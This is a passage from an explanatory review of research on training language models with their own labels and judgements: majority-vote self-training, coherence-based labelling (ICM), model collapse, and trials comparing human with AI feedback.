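The results depended heavily on when in training a model got true solutions. A 4B model that trained on easy puzzles with its own judgement and then on harder ones with true solutions reached 53.3%, the same as a model that had true solutions throughout. Reversing the order gave at most 48.0%. At least in this test, a developer with a limited supply of true solutions would do better to use them on the harder problems.

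The improvement looks like sharpening, in which training makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find but adds few new ones. Qi and colleagues report that after training, the model solved more puzzles on a single attempt, while the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts hardly changed.

The gains were also much smaller outside the puzzles. After training on 20,000 general reasoning questions, many of which had no answer that a program could check, the 4B model rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on one mathematics test and from 84.5% to 87.4% on word problems with tables. On school mathematics it stayed at about 89%.

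### Where repeated rounds stop

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) proposed a model of self-improvement in which the driving force is the difference between an AI system's ability to solve problems and its ability to verify solutions. In a simple version of this idea, let s be the quality of its solving and v the quality of its verifying. Each round raises s by a × (v − s) and v by b × (v − s), where b is smaller than a because training improves solving more directly. The difference v − s then shrinks by the same factor, 1 − a + b, every round, and so do the gains. They add up to a finite total:

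a × (v₀ − s₀) / (a − b),

where v₀ and s₀ are the starting values. If verifying didn't improve at all, b would be zero and solving would end up at the original level of verifying. If verifying improves as well, solving can pass that level, but it still stops.

The 4B model's results roughly follow this pattern. Three rounds on the easy puzzles took it from 31.0% to 40.7%, 43.3% and 44.1%, gains of 9.7, 2.6 and 0.8 points. Each gain is about 30% of the one before, so further rounds at that rate would level off at about 44.5%, still below the 46.6% from a single round with true solutions. This estimate is rough because it uses only three results, and optimistic because each is the best from four thresholds. In the third round, the other thresholds gave between 40.4% and 42.6%.

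### When wrong votes cancel

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that wrong votes should be judged by their combined effect on the model's parameters. The example of the 100 questions, in which 30 stayed permanently wrong, considers each question separately. But one update combines the gradients of many questions and changes parameters that all of them share. In the models the researchers measured, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. A wrong vote therefore does little damage to its own question, and matters only if many wrong votes push the parameters in the same direction.

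Suppose every question contributes a gradient of length 1. Wilson and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.022 between the gradients from true answers to different questions in Qwen3-4B-Base, so each gradient has a part of length √0.022 ≈ 0.15 in a common direction. In a batch of 256 questions, these parts add up to a useful signal of 256 × 0.15 ≈ 38. If 76 questions have wrong votes and their errors point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, leaving a total of about √76 ≈ 9. If the errors all pointed the same way, they would add up to 76, twice the useful signal.

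In practice the errors were almost unrelated. Wilson and colleagues compared the majority-vote update with the true-answer update on five Qwen and Llama models. After they corrected for the random choice of questions, the two updates pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error. They estimate that, in the first training batch, the majority-vote update made the true answer more likely on 82% of the 76 questions whose votes were wrong.

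They also corrupted the true labels, either at random or by answer length. Flipping a random fraction ε of the labels reverses that fraction's contribution, so the expected update is (1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε times the original. With 30% flipped, the expected update is 40% as long but has the same direction. Flipping by length, which marked the longest right answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as right, did far more harm. The cosine with the correct update fell to 0.29 with 20% of labels flipped and was negative with 31%.

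During training, right votes on some questions could correct wrong votes on others. Wilson and colleagues tested a model on 134 hard problems that it hadn't trained on. The majority vote was initially wrong on 66 of them. After 20 updates, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. In the earlier example, if training on the 70 questions taught the model a method that raised its accuracy on some of the others from 40% to above 50%, the majority votes on those would become right and the final accuracy could pass 70%.

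Training on true answers still gave better results than training on majority votes. On a test of 500 problems, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of the majority among 64 answers from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on true answers raised it to 84.5%. The gap was smaller for single answers, whose accuracy rose by 23.7 points with majority-vote training and 26.2 points with true answers. With majority-vote training, errors also built up from update to update slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Part of the gain may not come from the votes, because the trained model was a Qwen model, and Qwen models have improved in other experiments even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

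### Conditions under which the findings agree

The cancelling of errors and the collapse to a single answer come from different stages of training, so they need not contradict each other. Wilson and colleagues trained their model on about 5,100 questions, in 20 updates of 256 each, while the DAPO run peaked after 6,400 to 9,600. The DAPO run also used batches of only 16 questions, and in Qwen3-4B-Base the common signal begins to outweigh the noise at 40 to 50. Nobody has shown that larger batches would prevent the collapse, and when Wilson and colleagues doubled their batches to 512, the gap with true answers did not close.

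Errors from a habit of answering 0 don't cancel out, because the habit pushes every answer in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues expect trouble when training repeats the same questions until their errors accumulate. That fits the science run, which had gone through its 1,024 problems about 30 times, but it doesn't explain DAPO, where accuracy fell during the first pass.

The findings also differ on whether votes should come from the original model. Fixing the labels to that model's votes prevented collapse on DAPO with little loss of accuracy, but Wilson and colleagues found that fixed labels reproduced much less of the update that true answers would give. Fixed labels may make training slower but safer, which would be consistent with both findings.

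The experiments agree that self-training works best when the model is already right on most of its questions, its remaining errors differ from question to question, and training stops early. It is hard to stop early enough without a few known correct answers. The condition on errors matters most for corrections that depend on context. An assistant that assumes American conventions will put the month first in every program that handles dates and suggest a 20% tip in every country. These errors share the same bias, so training on a larger batch reinforces them.

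### Facts and reasoning

A model can't work out the score of an old basketball game by reasoning. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) still found a gap between a model's ability to produce facts and its ability to check them, and traced the source of that gap.

Researchers invented 150 facts, for example that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and fine-tuned eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it. After further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the invented ones collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly and then levelled off. People also find it easier to recognise a name in a question than to recall it unprompted.

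Commercial models show a similar gap. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. When asked to check a score, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If it judged its own answers equally well, it would keep 40 right answers and 6 wrong ones out of every 100, so 87% of the answers it kept would be right, a gap of 37 points. This estimate is probably too generous, because Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong scores, and a model is likely to find its own wrong answers more convincing. They didn't try training on such judgements.

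Selection also requires the right answer to be among the drafts. Early in learning, a model may confirm a fact fairly reliably but almost never produce it. If the right answer appears once in a thousand attempts, a good judge that sees ten drafts will usually have no correct draft to choose. More reasoning didn't help GPT 5.4 or Gemini 3 state more facts or check them better overall.

Models can also have trouble judging answers about facts that change. Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer to each invented fact and continued training. The models switched to giving the new answer, but when asked to check, they accepted both the new answer and the old one. Commercial models were also worse at rejecting an incorrect chart position for a song if the song had held that position a week earlier or later. Suppose a pharmacy in Leeds moves its closing time from six to eight. A model may learn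 the new time and still approve an answer that gives the old one, because its training didn't include the information that the old time was no longer correct. A person who knows about the change can provide that information in a sentence.

### Training on unselected text

All these methods select or weight a model's answers before training on them. Training on everything a model writes is riskier. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that when each new model trains on text from the previous one, rare content disappears first, and the output eventually becomes much less like human writing.

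Rare content can disappear when models train on the output of earlier models. Suppose one date program in 100 puts the year first, and each generation of a model trains on 100 programs from the generation before. The chance that a sample contains no year-first program is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If that happens, the format is lost because the next model has no examples to learn it from.

Errors in common content build up as well. Suppose a model only has to estimate an average from n measurements with variance σ². The first estimate has an error variance of σ²/n. If each later generation discards the old data and draws n new values around the previous estimate, it adds another σ²/n. After k generations, the error variance is k × σ²/n. With k = 100, the typical error is √100 = 10 times that of the first estimate.

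Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that this result depends on throwing the old data away. If each generation adds its output to the real data and all earlier output, the new values make up only 1/k of the pool in generation k. They shift the average by 1/k of their own error and add only 1/k² as much variance. The total is

(σ²/n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²),

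which never exceeds 1.65 × σ²/n. After 100 generations the typical error is about 1.3 times the original instead of 10 times, and a year-first program in the real data is still there for the next model to learn from.

Accumulating data is more realistic than replacing it, because new text on the web joins the old. Shafayat and colleagues say it is an open question how far these results apply to reinforcement learning, where a model doesn't copy its own text directly. The DAPO collapse had a different cause, a reward that favoured uniform answers. Keeping old data also doesn't correct its original flaws. If the first sample left out the year-first clinics, or if a clinic later changes its format, adding the model's own programs to the pool won't fix the problem.

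## Labels a model chooses for their coherence

A majority vote compares a model's answers to one question, so it can't catch a mistake that the model makes nearly every time. The model's answers to other questions may contain evidence against that mistake. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the method that failed in the poem experiment, uses this evidence by searching for labels that fit together across a set of examples. Wen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, report that models trained on such labels did about as well as models trained on true answers, and did better on one task than models trained on human judgements. This result is probably the strongest published case against premise 3, that a model cannot produce an equivalent signal from its own outputs.

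### The score

Each example is a claim that needs the label True or False, such as "this solution is correct" or "answer A is more helpful than answer B". ICM gives a set of labelled examples D the score

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D).

P(D) measures how well each label follows from the others. The method hides one label, shows the pre-trained model all the other labeled examples, and takes the logarithm of the probability the model gives the hidden label. It does this for every example and adds up the results. P(D) is therefore never above zero, and is close to zero when the labels are easy to predict from each other. I(D) counts logical contradictions, and α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions.

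Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 contradict each other, as do claims 3 and 4. The probabilities in this table are invented. I(D) counts each contradictory pair twice because the formula includes both orders of the pair.

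| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the rest | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) with α = 1 | U(D) with α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 | −102.2 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −4.82 | −240.8 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 | −14.3 |

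The labels in the top row follow the ordinary meaning of "harmless". Reversing all of them is just as consistent, but the model was trained on much text that treats honesty as the harmless option, so it predicts the reversed labels less confidently. The third row mixes the two meanings, so each label is hard to predict from the other three.

Marking everything True gives the most predictable labels, because a model that has just read three Trues will predict another. Those labels contain no information about harm. With α = 1, their contradictions are enough to rule them out, but with α = 50, the value Wen and colleagues started from, they would score highest. The researchers found that maximising the score left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly.

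### The search on four claims

Two thousand examples have 2^2000 possible sets of labels, far too many to try. ICM starts with a few random labels, usually eight, and adds or changes one at a time. With α = 1 and a single random label, a search on the four claims could go like this:

1. The search marks claim 1 True at random. With nothing else to go on, the model gives that label a probability of 0.3, so the score is ln 0.3 = −1.20.
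2. It draws claim 2, which the model would label True. That contradicts claim 1, so the search compares the consistent options for the pair. The better one marks claim 1 False and claim 2 True, with each label 80% predictable from the other. The score rises to 2 × ln 0.8 = −0.45, and the search keeps the change, which removes the random mistake.
3. It draws claim 4, and the model labels it True. Each label is now 85% predictable, but a third label adds a third negative term, so the score slips to −0.49. The search will almost certainly accept this small drop.
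4. It draws claim 3, and the model labels it False. Each label is 90% predictable, the score rises to −0.42, and the search keeps the label.

A search that accepted only improvements could get stuck with a mediocre set of labels, so ICM sometimes accepts a change that lowers the score. It does so with probability e^(Δ/T), where Δ is the change in the score and T is a "temperature" that starts at 10 and gradually falls. A change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82% chance of acceptance at the first step and about 21% after 1,000 steps. The search can also return to an example it has already labelled. It took two to four steps per example on average. Starting from labels that were all wrong reduced the final accuracy only moderately.

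The ban on contradictions mattered much more on some tasks than on others. When Wen and colleagues removed it, the search almost always gave every example the same label on a task that compares two answers, but rarely did so on a task about common misconceptions.

### Results against true and human labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks, with between 2,000 and 2,600 training examples for each of the first three. In GSM8K verification, the model judges whether a solution to a school mathematics problem is correct. In TruthfulQA, it judges answers to questions that invite a common misconception. Alpaca asks which of two answers to a request is more helpful and harmless, and the last task asks which of two blog posts a man wrote. The figures show the percentage of test examples that Llama models judged correctly after training on, or reading, each kind of label:

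| Task | Comparison labels | With comparison labels | With ICM labels | With GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K verification | True answers | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 |
| TruthfulQA | True answers | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 |
| Alpaca | Crowdworkers' choices | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 |
| Author's gender | Authors' own statements | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.0 |

Without any examples, the same pre-trained models scored 48% on the mathematics task, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca, the same as guessing. On the blog posts, people got about 60% right. ICM also beat labels from GPT-4o, a larger model trained on a lot of human feedback.

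The researchers write that they were sceptical of these results, which looked too good. They removed the true labels from the data files and ran the method again. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code on another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Who supplied the human labels

The Alpaca result compares ICM with rather weak human labels. Each training example was labelled by one annotator, while the test used the majority of four. If each annotator independently picks the more popular answer 75% of the time, a majority of three picks it 84% of the time. ICM's labels predicted a group's choices better than one person's labels did, but one person's labels are easier to beat than several people's combined judgement. A model learns what counts as a helpful answer from text by a huge number of people, so its labels may resemble a group's view more than any one annotator's do.

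For the blog posts, Wen and colleagues hired five native English speakers with experience in reading and writing. The annotators had never met the bloggers and had to guess their gender from style and subject. The true labels were the genders the bloggers had stated themselves. The experiment therefore shows that a model can guess better than people who don't know the answer, but the correct answer still comes from the people who do. Similarly, an assistant might well be better than OpenAI's contractors at guessing what a customer meant, without knowing it better than the customer does.

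The TruthfulQA result has a different problem. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the 2026 stress test, reports that ICM's rule against contradictions used the true labels. If two answers to a question had the same true label, ICM had to give them the same label. For example, one question asks for the largest European city that doesn't host a national government, and the answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg share a label. The model only has to choose between calling all four true and calling all four false. That choice is easy because the answers contradict each other and can't all be true. A model that is sure about London also doesn't have to judge the other three. Leaked labels may therefore explain part of ICM's 90.9%.

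### Simpler methods and larger datasets

Shrivastava and colleagues also asked how much of the improvement needs a search for coherence. They put two examples with random labels before each question. This alone recovered 53% to 93% of the performance gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. Using the model's own predictions as the next round's examples, and removing contradictions between rounds, recovered 83% to 100% of the gap.

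Random labels contain no information about the right answers, so the examples must help by showing the model what kind of question it faces and how to reply, much as the word "Wait" triggers knowledge that a model already has. This supports the general case against premise 3 by showing how little it can take to get good judgements from a pre-trained model. It also makes it less impressive that ICM does as well as true labels, since methods that take much less work come close on the same tasks.

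The original prompts also ended with a stray space, which lowers a Llama model's scores. Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% on the blog posts without examples, instead of the reported 65%, and about 78% with true labels. They aren't sure that the space explains the difference, but their figures leave little room for any method to improve the score.

They had trouble reproducing ICM itself. Using the published code, they saw the accuracy of its Alpaca labels rise to about 75% and then fall to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings matched their own, and other researchers reported similar problems. True labels would show when to stop the search, but people who need ICM don't have them.

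The results also depend on the size of the training set. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased it from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000 on the mathematics and Alpaca tasks, training on true labels gained about 10 more percentage points. The simple methods gained less, in most cases nothing, and some runs fell to between 50% and 55%. The researchers suggest that a small training set mostly draws out abilities a model already has, while a large one teaches it new ones, which the model's own labels can't do. They did not test ICM at this size because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of examples. Labelling 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four high-end graphics processors.

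### An assistant trained without human preference labels

To train a complete assistant, Wen and colleagues used a faster version of ICM. A pre-trained Claude 4 Sonnet model first labelled 5,000 pairs of answers by judging whether the claim "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B" was true. The method then split the pairs into groups, fine-tuned a copy of the model on all but one group, and used that copy to relabel the remaining group. Where two labels in a group contradicted each other, it kept the one the copy was more confident in. After several rounds, Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on the resulting labels and a second on production-grade human labels.

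Each reward model then guided reinforcement learning on 250,000 attempts at mathematics, code, chat and other requests. The two resulting assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human preference labels was worse at mathematics and code but better at safety and chat, and it learned up to 2.5 times as fast on chat. It may have learned faster because the self-generated labels were cleaner, or because they rewarded what the model was already likely to write.

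A third reward model, built for Claude 4 Opus, graded both assistants, and no person compared their answers. If that grader was trained on human judgements, as seems likely, people's preferences were still the measure of success. A grader from the same company might also favour some of the same kinds of answers as the pre-trained model, so a high score could partly reflect that similarity.

In a more direct comparison, on answer pairs with known labels, the reward model trained on 5,000 human labels was better on average than the one trained on 5,000 self-generated labels, which was right 79% of the time. On two hard test sets, one on chat and one on mathematics, the model trained on human labels scored 66%, while most of the others were close to guessing. But training on 5,000 self-labelled pairs gave a reward model that did 6% better than training on only 512 human-labelled pairs. Human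 labels contained information that the model's own labels lacked, but a developer needed thousands of them to benefit.

People still contributed to the assistant trained without their labels. They chose the qualities to ask for, the rule that A and B can't each be better than the other, and the requests to practise on. The qualities, "helpful, harmless, and honest", are general ones that nearly all users want. The experiment didn't test wishes specific to one user, such as keeping a brother's divorce out of a wedding speech.

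### Where the supervision comes from

ICM works without being given any correct answers. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is possible because the supervision is already in the pre-trained model. The paper defines coherence as the probability of a whole set of labels, computed by predicting each label from the ones before it. ICM uses a closely related score but predicts each label from all the others.

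A more probable set of labels also has a shorter description. Ten labels that are each 50% predictable take ten bits to write down, while ten that are each 90% predictable take about 1.5. Preferring short descriptions is a standard way to avoid learning noise. Qiu and colleagues prove that, among methods of this kind that also have a few true labels, the best accuracy guarantee comes from measuring length with the probabilities closest to the distribution of real answers. A pre-trained language model is the best available source of these probabilities. The case for success without any true labels depends on a conjecture.

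On this account, coherence helps when most of what the model has learned about a subject is right, because a stray mistake then conflicts with the rest. When the model's beliefs are wrong in a consistent way, as with an assistant that always puts the month first in dates, the mistakes agree with each other, so a search for coherence has no basis for rejecting them.

Wen and colleagues also found that ICM's labels worked better in prompts than randomly altered labels of equal accuracy. They attribute this to ICM's labels matching the model's own understanding of the task. Another possible explanation is that ICM's mistakes fall on borderline cases, where a wrong label misleads the model only slightly, while a random alteration can mark a plainly wrong sum as correct.

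### When another feature is more salient than truth

Several features of a dataset can each produce a coherent set of labels. For example, political comments can be sorted by whether they are accurate or by whether they are left-wing. ICM gives a higher score to the sorting that the model predicts more confidently, so the result depends on which feature is more salient to the model. Canavan and colleagues built datasets to test methods under this condition and two others that ordinary benchmarks avoid, and no method they tested was reliable under any of the three.

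In place of ICM, they tested a method that takes less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy. It feeds a model's predictions back to it as examples. They also tested several probes, which read a judgement from a model's internal activity instead of its output. One looks for a direction in the activity along which a statement and its denial get opposite scores. Another learns a direction from labelled easy questions about which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that it will also mark truth on hard questions.

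The political test used data from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, in which accuracy and political leaning were unrelated. The prompt asked about accuracy, but most methods tracked leaning. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method's labels matched leaning better, as they should. Only methods that combined many probes followed accuracy when the prompt asked about it, and the same combinations failed on a test with online comments. In that test, the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, but most methods tracked whether it was toxic at least as closely.

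The model had only 8 billion parameters and may have lacked the knowledge of American politics needed to check the comments. That would explain why its labels were about as accurate as guessing, but not why they followed political leaning. A mathematics test avoids most of this doubt, because the researchers could compare the same problems with and without a distraction. They added a sentence in which a professor endorsed one of two solutions, chosen at random, and the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. For most methods, accuracy fell by less than 5 points when one solution had extra exclamation marks, and by less than 2 when the tense was changed.

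A person could settle which feature is meant with very few labels. Suppose one set of labels follows accuracy and another follows leaning. Somebody who judges accuracy correctly 80% of the time checks 15 comments on which the two sets disagree. If her mistakes are independent, there is a 99.6% chance that most of her judgements will match the set that follows accuracy. Her judgements would not help if she based them on each comment's leaning.

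### Rare cases and questions without answers

People often want a model to find something rare, such as one malicious program among harmless ones. Canavan and colleagues tested methods for doing this on sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. They measured how often each method rated a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one. Random guessing would score 50%. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, only the probe trained on labelled number comparisons scored above 75%. It reached 87% with a 70-billion-parameter model but 67% with an 8-billion-parameter one.

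Methods that learn by dividing examples into two groups can struggle when one group is rare. In the version of repeated prompting that Shrivastava and colleagues describe, the model sees equal numbers of examples from each class. If 1% of 500 sequences are malicious, there are only five to show, so at least 11 of the 16 "suspicious" examples in a prompt would be safe. Rarity didn't always do harm, though. On mathematics, two kinds of probe did as well or better when every training solution was wrong, and got worse only when every solution was right.

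The methods were also overconfident on political value claims, which have no determinate answer, when the researchers mixed these claims with mathematics problems. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the same work, adds that repeated prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. Those labels are coherent, and a developer who agreed with them or didn't check them would have seen no sign of a problem in the score.

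### Moral judgements

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". With each of four open models, ICM's labels agreed with people's judgements at least 81% of the time on a sample from Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgements. This was better than prompting chat models and roughly equal to fine-tuning on human labels. However, the fine-tuning on human labels started from chat models and the fine-tuning on ICM's labels from pre-trained ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

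Accuracy on ETHICS, a benchmark of short moral scenarios, varied by type of question. On everyday cases, such as feeding a neighbour's dog expired meat, ICM raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 65% to 86%. On utilitarian comparisons, which ask which of two experiences is more pleasant, the same model improved only from 52% to 60%. ETHICS used annotators from the United States, Canada and Britain and discarded scenarios on which they disagreed. The high scores therefore show that models can reproduce judgments that English-speaking annotators mostly agree on, and the benchmark leaves out many of the cases where the right answer depends on who is asking.

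ICM also reduced the error rate on a test of bias to 4%, from about 12% for pre-trained models and 10% for chat models. The test combines 38 statements about human rights with 213 groups of people, and a model should judge that every group has the same rights. ICM is well suited to this test because it rewards predictable labels, which pushes the model towards giving the same answer for every group.

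In a final experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues trained one assistant with a reward model based on ICM's labels and another with one based on human labels. The ICM reward model was slightly less accurate, but the assistant trained with it won 71.7% of comparisons with the other. The description of the test doesn't name the judge, so the result is hard to interpret.

### The values of particular groups

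A test closer to context-dependent correction asks a model to label answers as a particular group would. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) told Llama 70B which country or political party a group belonged to and used ICM to label survey questions for that group. With these labelled questions as examples in its prompt, the model predicted a country's most common answer to new questions 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% when the examples had true labels. For American political affiliations, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. The model scored about eight points lower on both surveys when the examples had equally accurate but less coherent labels.

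The prompt names the group, which is the deciding fact, and the model's training data covers many groups well enough for the model to use it. The model does less well when the data on a group is sparse or the group is divided. ICM's examples didn't significantly improve predictions for Nigeria, Russia or American independents, and they made predictions for Brazil worse. The scores also count only a group's most common answer, so a good score for Turkey doesn't help a Turkish user who disagrees with most of her compatriots.

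ICM has the least confidence in labels that the others predict poorly, which gives some indication of where human labels would help. For groups that the model had little information about, Mahbub and colleagues asked people to label the questions with the lowest confidence. The model then predicted other answers better than with the same number of human labels on arbitrary questions. This method wouldn't have caught the mistake on PolitiFact's comments if the model had high confidence in its labels for their leaning.

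## Human and model feedback compared in training

Coherence labelling did about as well as human labels on several tasks, but those results compare only the accuracy of the finished models. A developer choosing between human and model feedback also has to consider what each costs and how much it can improve the model. Which source is more effective can therefore depend on the measure used.

### Four meanings of "effective"

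Suppose a hospital group is training an assistant to write appointment letters, and 60% of its letters are acceptable before training. Clinic staff can correct letters for $5 each, or a second model can label them for 5 cents each. The figures in this table are invented:

| Measure | Staff corrections | Model labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per item: acceptable letters after 100 items | 70% | 62% |
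| Gain per dollar: acceptable letters after spending $500 | 70% | 78% |
| Best level reachable with any number of items | 95% | 80% |
| Unfamiliar cases: acceptable letters at a clinic absent from the training data, after $500 | 65% | 72% |

Per item, staff corrections help five times as much as the model's labels, adding 10 points compared with 2. But $500 pays for either 100 corrections or 10,000 labels, and that many labels add 18 points. If the group can afford to keep paying for more, staff corrections eventually give better results, because the model's labels level off at 80%. The labels do better at the new clinic because 10,000 letters cover more situations than 100.

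The amount of data matters too, since the first hundred corrections usually add more than the tenth hundred. Published trials tend to measure only one or two of these four factors.

### Preference labels from people and from PaLM 2

The best-known trial that changes only the source of the labels is Google's *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023). For each task, the researchers ran reinforcement learning twice from the same fine-tuned model, once with a reward model fitted to human labels and once with a reward model fitted to a language model's labels for the same comparisons. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, helpful conversation and harmless conversation. The human labels came from existing OpenAI and Anthropic datasets.

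PaLM 2 Large supplied the model labels used to train the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra Small. The labelling model read two answers and assigned probabilities to "1" and "2". It sometimes favoured an answer because of its position, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

Human evaluators preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, and the human-feedback model's 73% of the time. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant. When evaluators compared the two trained models directly, they chose the AI-feedback model 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful conversation. On harmless conversation, they rated 88% of the AI-feedback model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback model and 64% for the starting model. Lee and colleagues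 estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

The tie is less surprising because PaLM 2 and the human annotators had the same information. Both read the same post and two summaries, and neither knew who wanted the summary or why. Both sets of labels were also used to train reward models of the smallest size, which may have missed finer distinctions in either set.

Results from a variant of the method suggest that some blurring did happen. The variant drops the reward model and instead has the labelling model rate each answer from 1 to 10 during training. The reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, so 60% on 8 and 40% on 7 gives 7.6. When both versions used PaLM 2 Extra Small as the labeller, evaluators preferred the variant's summaries 60% of the time.

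For helpful conversation, the model giving the ratings was an exact copy of the model at the start of training, so the correction was self-generated. Human evaluators preferred the trained model to the original 66% of the time. This counts against premise 3, that a model cannot produce an equivalent signal from its own outputs, at least for a quality as general as helpfulness.

PaLM 2 Large agreed with the human choice on 78% of clear-cut summary pairs, and PaLM 2 Extra Small on only 62.7%. Yet training a model through a reward model based on the small model's labels produced summaries that beat the starting model's 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% achieved with the large model's labels. One possible reason is that unrelated errors largely cancel out, as they did with wrong majority votes. With 37.3% of labels wrong, the expected update would still be about a quarter as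 long as with correct labels, though training might need more data.

A more accurate labeller doesn't always train a better model, so agreement with human labels is a poor substitute for a training trial. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) tried a reward model that scored higher than its chosen judge on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. In early experiments, fine-tuning on the reward model's scores made the resulting models significantly worse.

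Lee and colleagues found that human and AI feedback both made answers longer, which can sway evaluators, but that both trained models still beat the starting model after a correction for length. On a fourth dataset, neither kind of feedback gave a meaningful improvement after that correction. In the summaries, the researchers noticed that the human-feedback model sometimes invented plausible details, such as the writer's age, while the AI-feedback model sometimes wrote run-on sentences. They found no significant difference in quality in a check of 70 examples. For medicine, law and employment, they still recommend trained human experts as the gold standard.

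### Whether the gain came from the feedback

In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) questioned how much AI feedback itself improves models. Many open models learned first from demonstrations by GPT-3.5 and then from preference labels by GPT-4, so an improvement in the second step might show only that GPT-4 was stronger than GPT-3.5.

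To test this, they took requests from a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT and trained base models from several families in three ways:

1. Fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers to all the requests.
2. Fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the requests, then DPO with GPT-4's preference labels on the rest.
3. Fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers to all the requests.

The second method usually beat the first, often by more than 10 percentage points on AlpacaEval, but the third matched or beat the second for every base model. When GPT-4 also wrote the demonstrations for the first 10%, its preference labels on the rest led to little or no further improvement. The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4.

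They explain the result with a simplified example of 100 possible answers, ranked by quality. A strong teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and a weak student's around the 40th. Imitating the teacher takes the student to about the 80th. Feedback on its own answers also improves the student, but it rarely writes an answer as good as the teacher's, so even a perfect judge has almost none of that quality to choose from.

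Sharma and colleagues warn that the finding doesn't carry over to human feedback. People who have to write hundreds of answers may not write good ones, but they can still recognise a good one, so their comparisons can teach a model things that their demonstrations leave out. Comparing answers also takes people less work than writing them, while a model may need more computing to read two long answers than to write one.

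The objection applies more to the size of the gains in Google's trial than to the tie between human and model feedback. The summary model was first trained on Reddit users' own summaries, and evaluators preferred the summaries from both final models to the users' about 80% of the time. Almost any competent feedback could improve on such weak demonstrations. But the human-feedback and model-feedback runs started from the same model, so the weak demonstrations gave neither an advantage.

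### Written feedback on programs

In one trial, written feedback from people worked much better than written feedback from a model. In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) took beginner-level Python tasks for which CodeGen, a 6.1-billion-parameter model, had produced no correct program. Annotators explained what was wrong with one attempt at each task. One program, for example, added up the three smallest numbers in a list instead of the three smallest positive numbers.

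For 44 tasks, the annotators' feedback and corrected programs trained a copy of CodeGen to make repairs. That repair model then used human feedback on another 128 tasks, and for 78 of them at least one repair passed the unit tests. Those 78 programs became the training data for the final model. In the comparison condition, InstructGPT wrote both the feedback and the repairs. The table gives the share of test tasks that each model solved in a single attempt:

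| Training data | Solved |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| The dataset's own solutions | 22% |
| Programs that people repaired | 33% |
| The repair model's programs, using human feedback | 36% |
| InstructGPT's repairs, with one worked example in its prompt | 19% |
| InstructGPT's repairs, with two worked examples | 25% |

Using more InstructGPT feedback, on up to 200 tasks, improved results slightly, but they remained worse than those from 122 pieces of human feedback. Of those 122 pieces, 44 were for the repair model and 78 for the final model. In a sample of 50 pieces from each source, human feedback addressed an average of 1.8 bugs and InstructGPT feedback 1.1. Every program was wrong, but InstructGPT labelled 14% of them as needing no correction.

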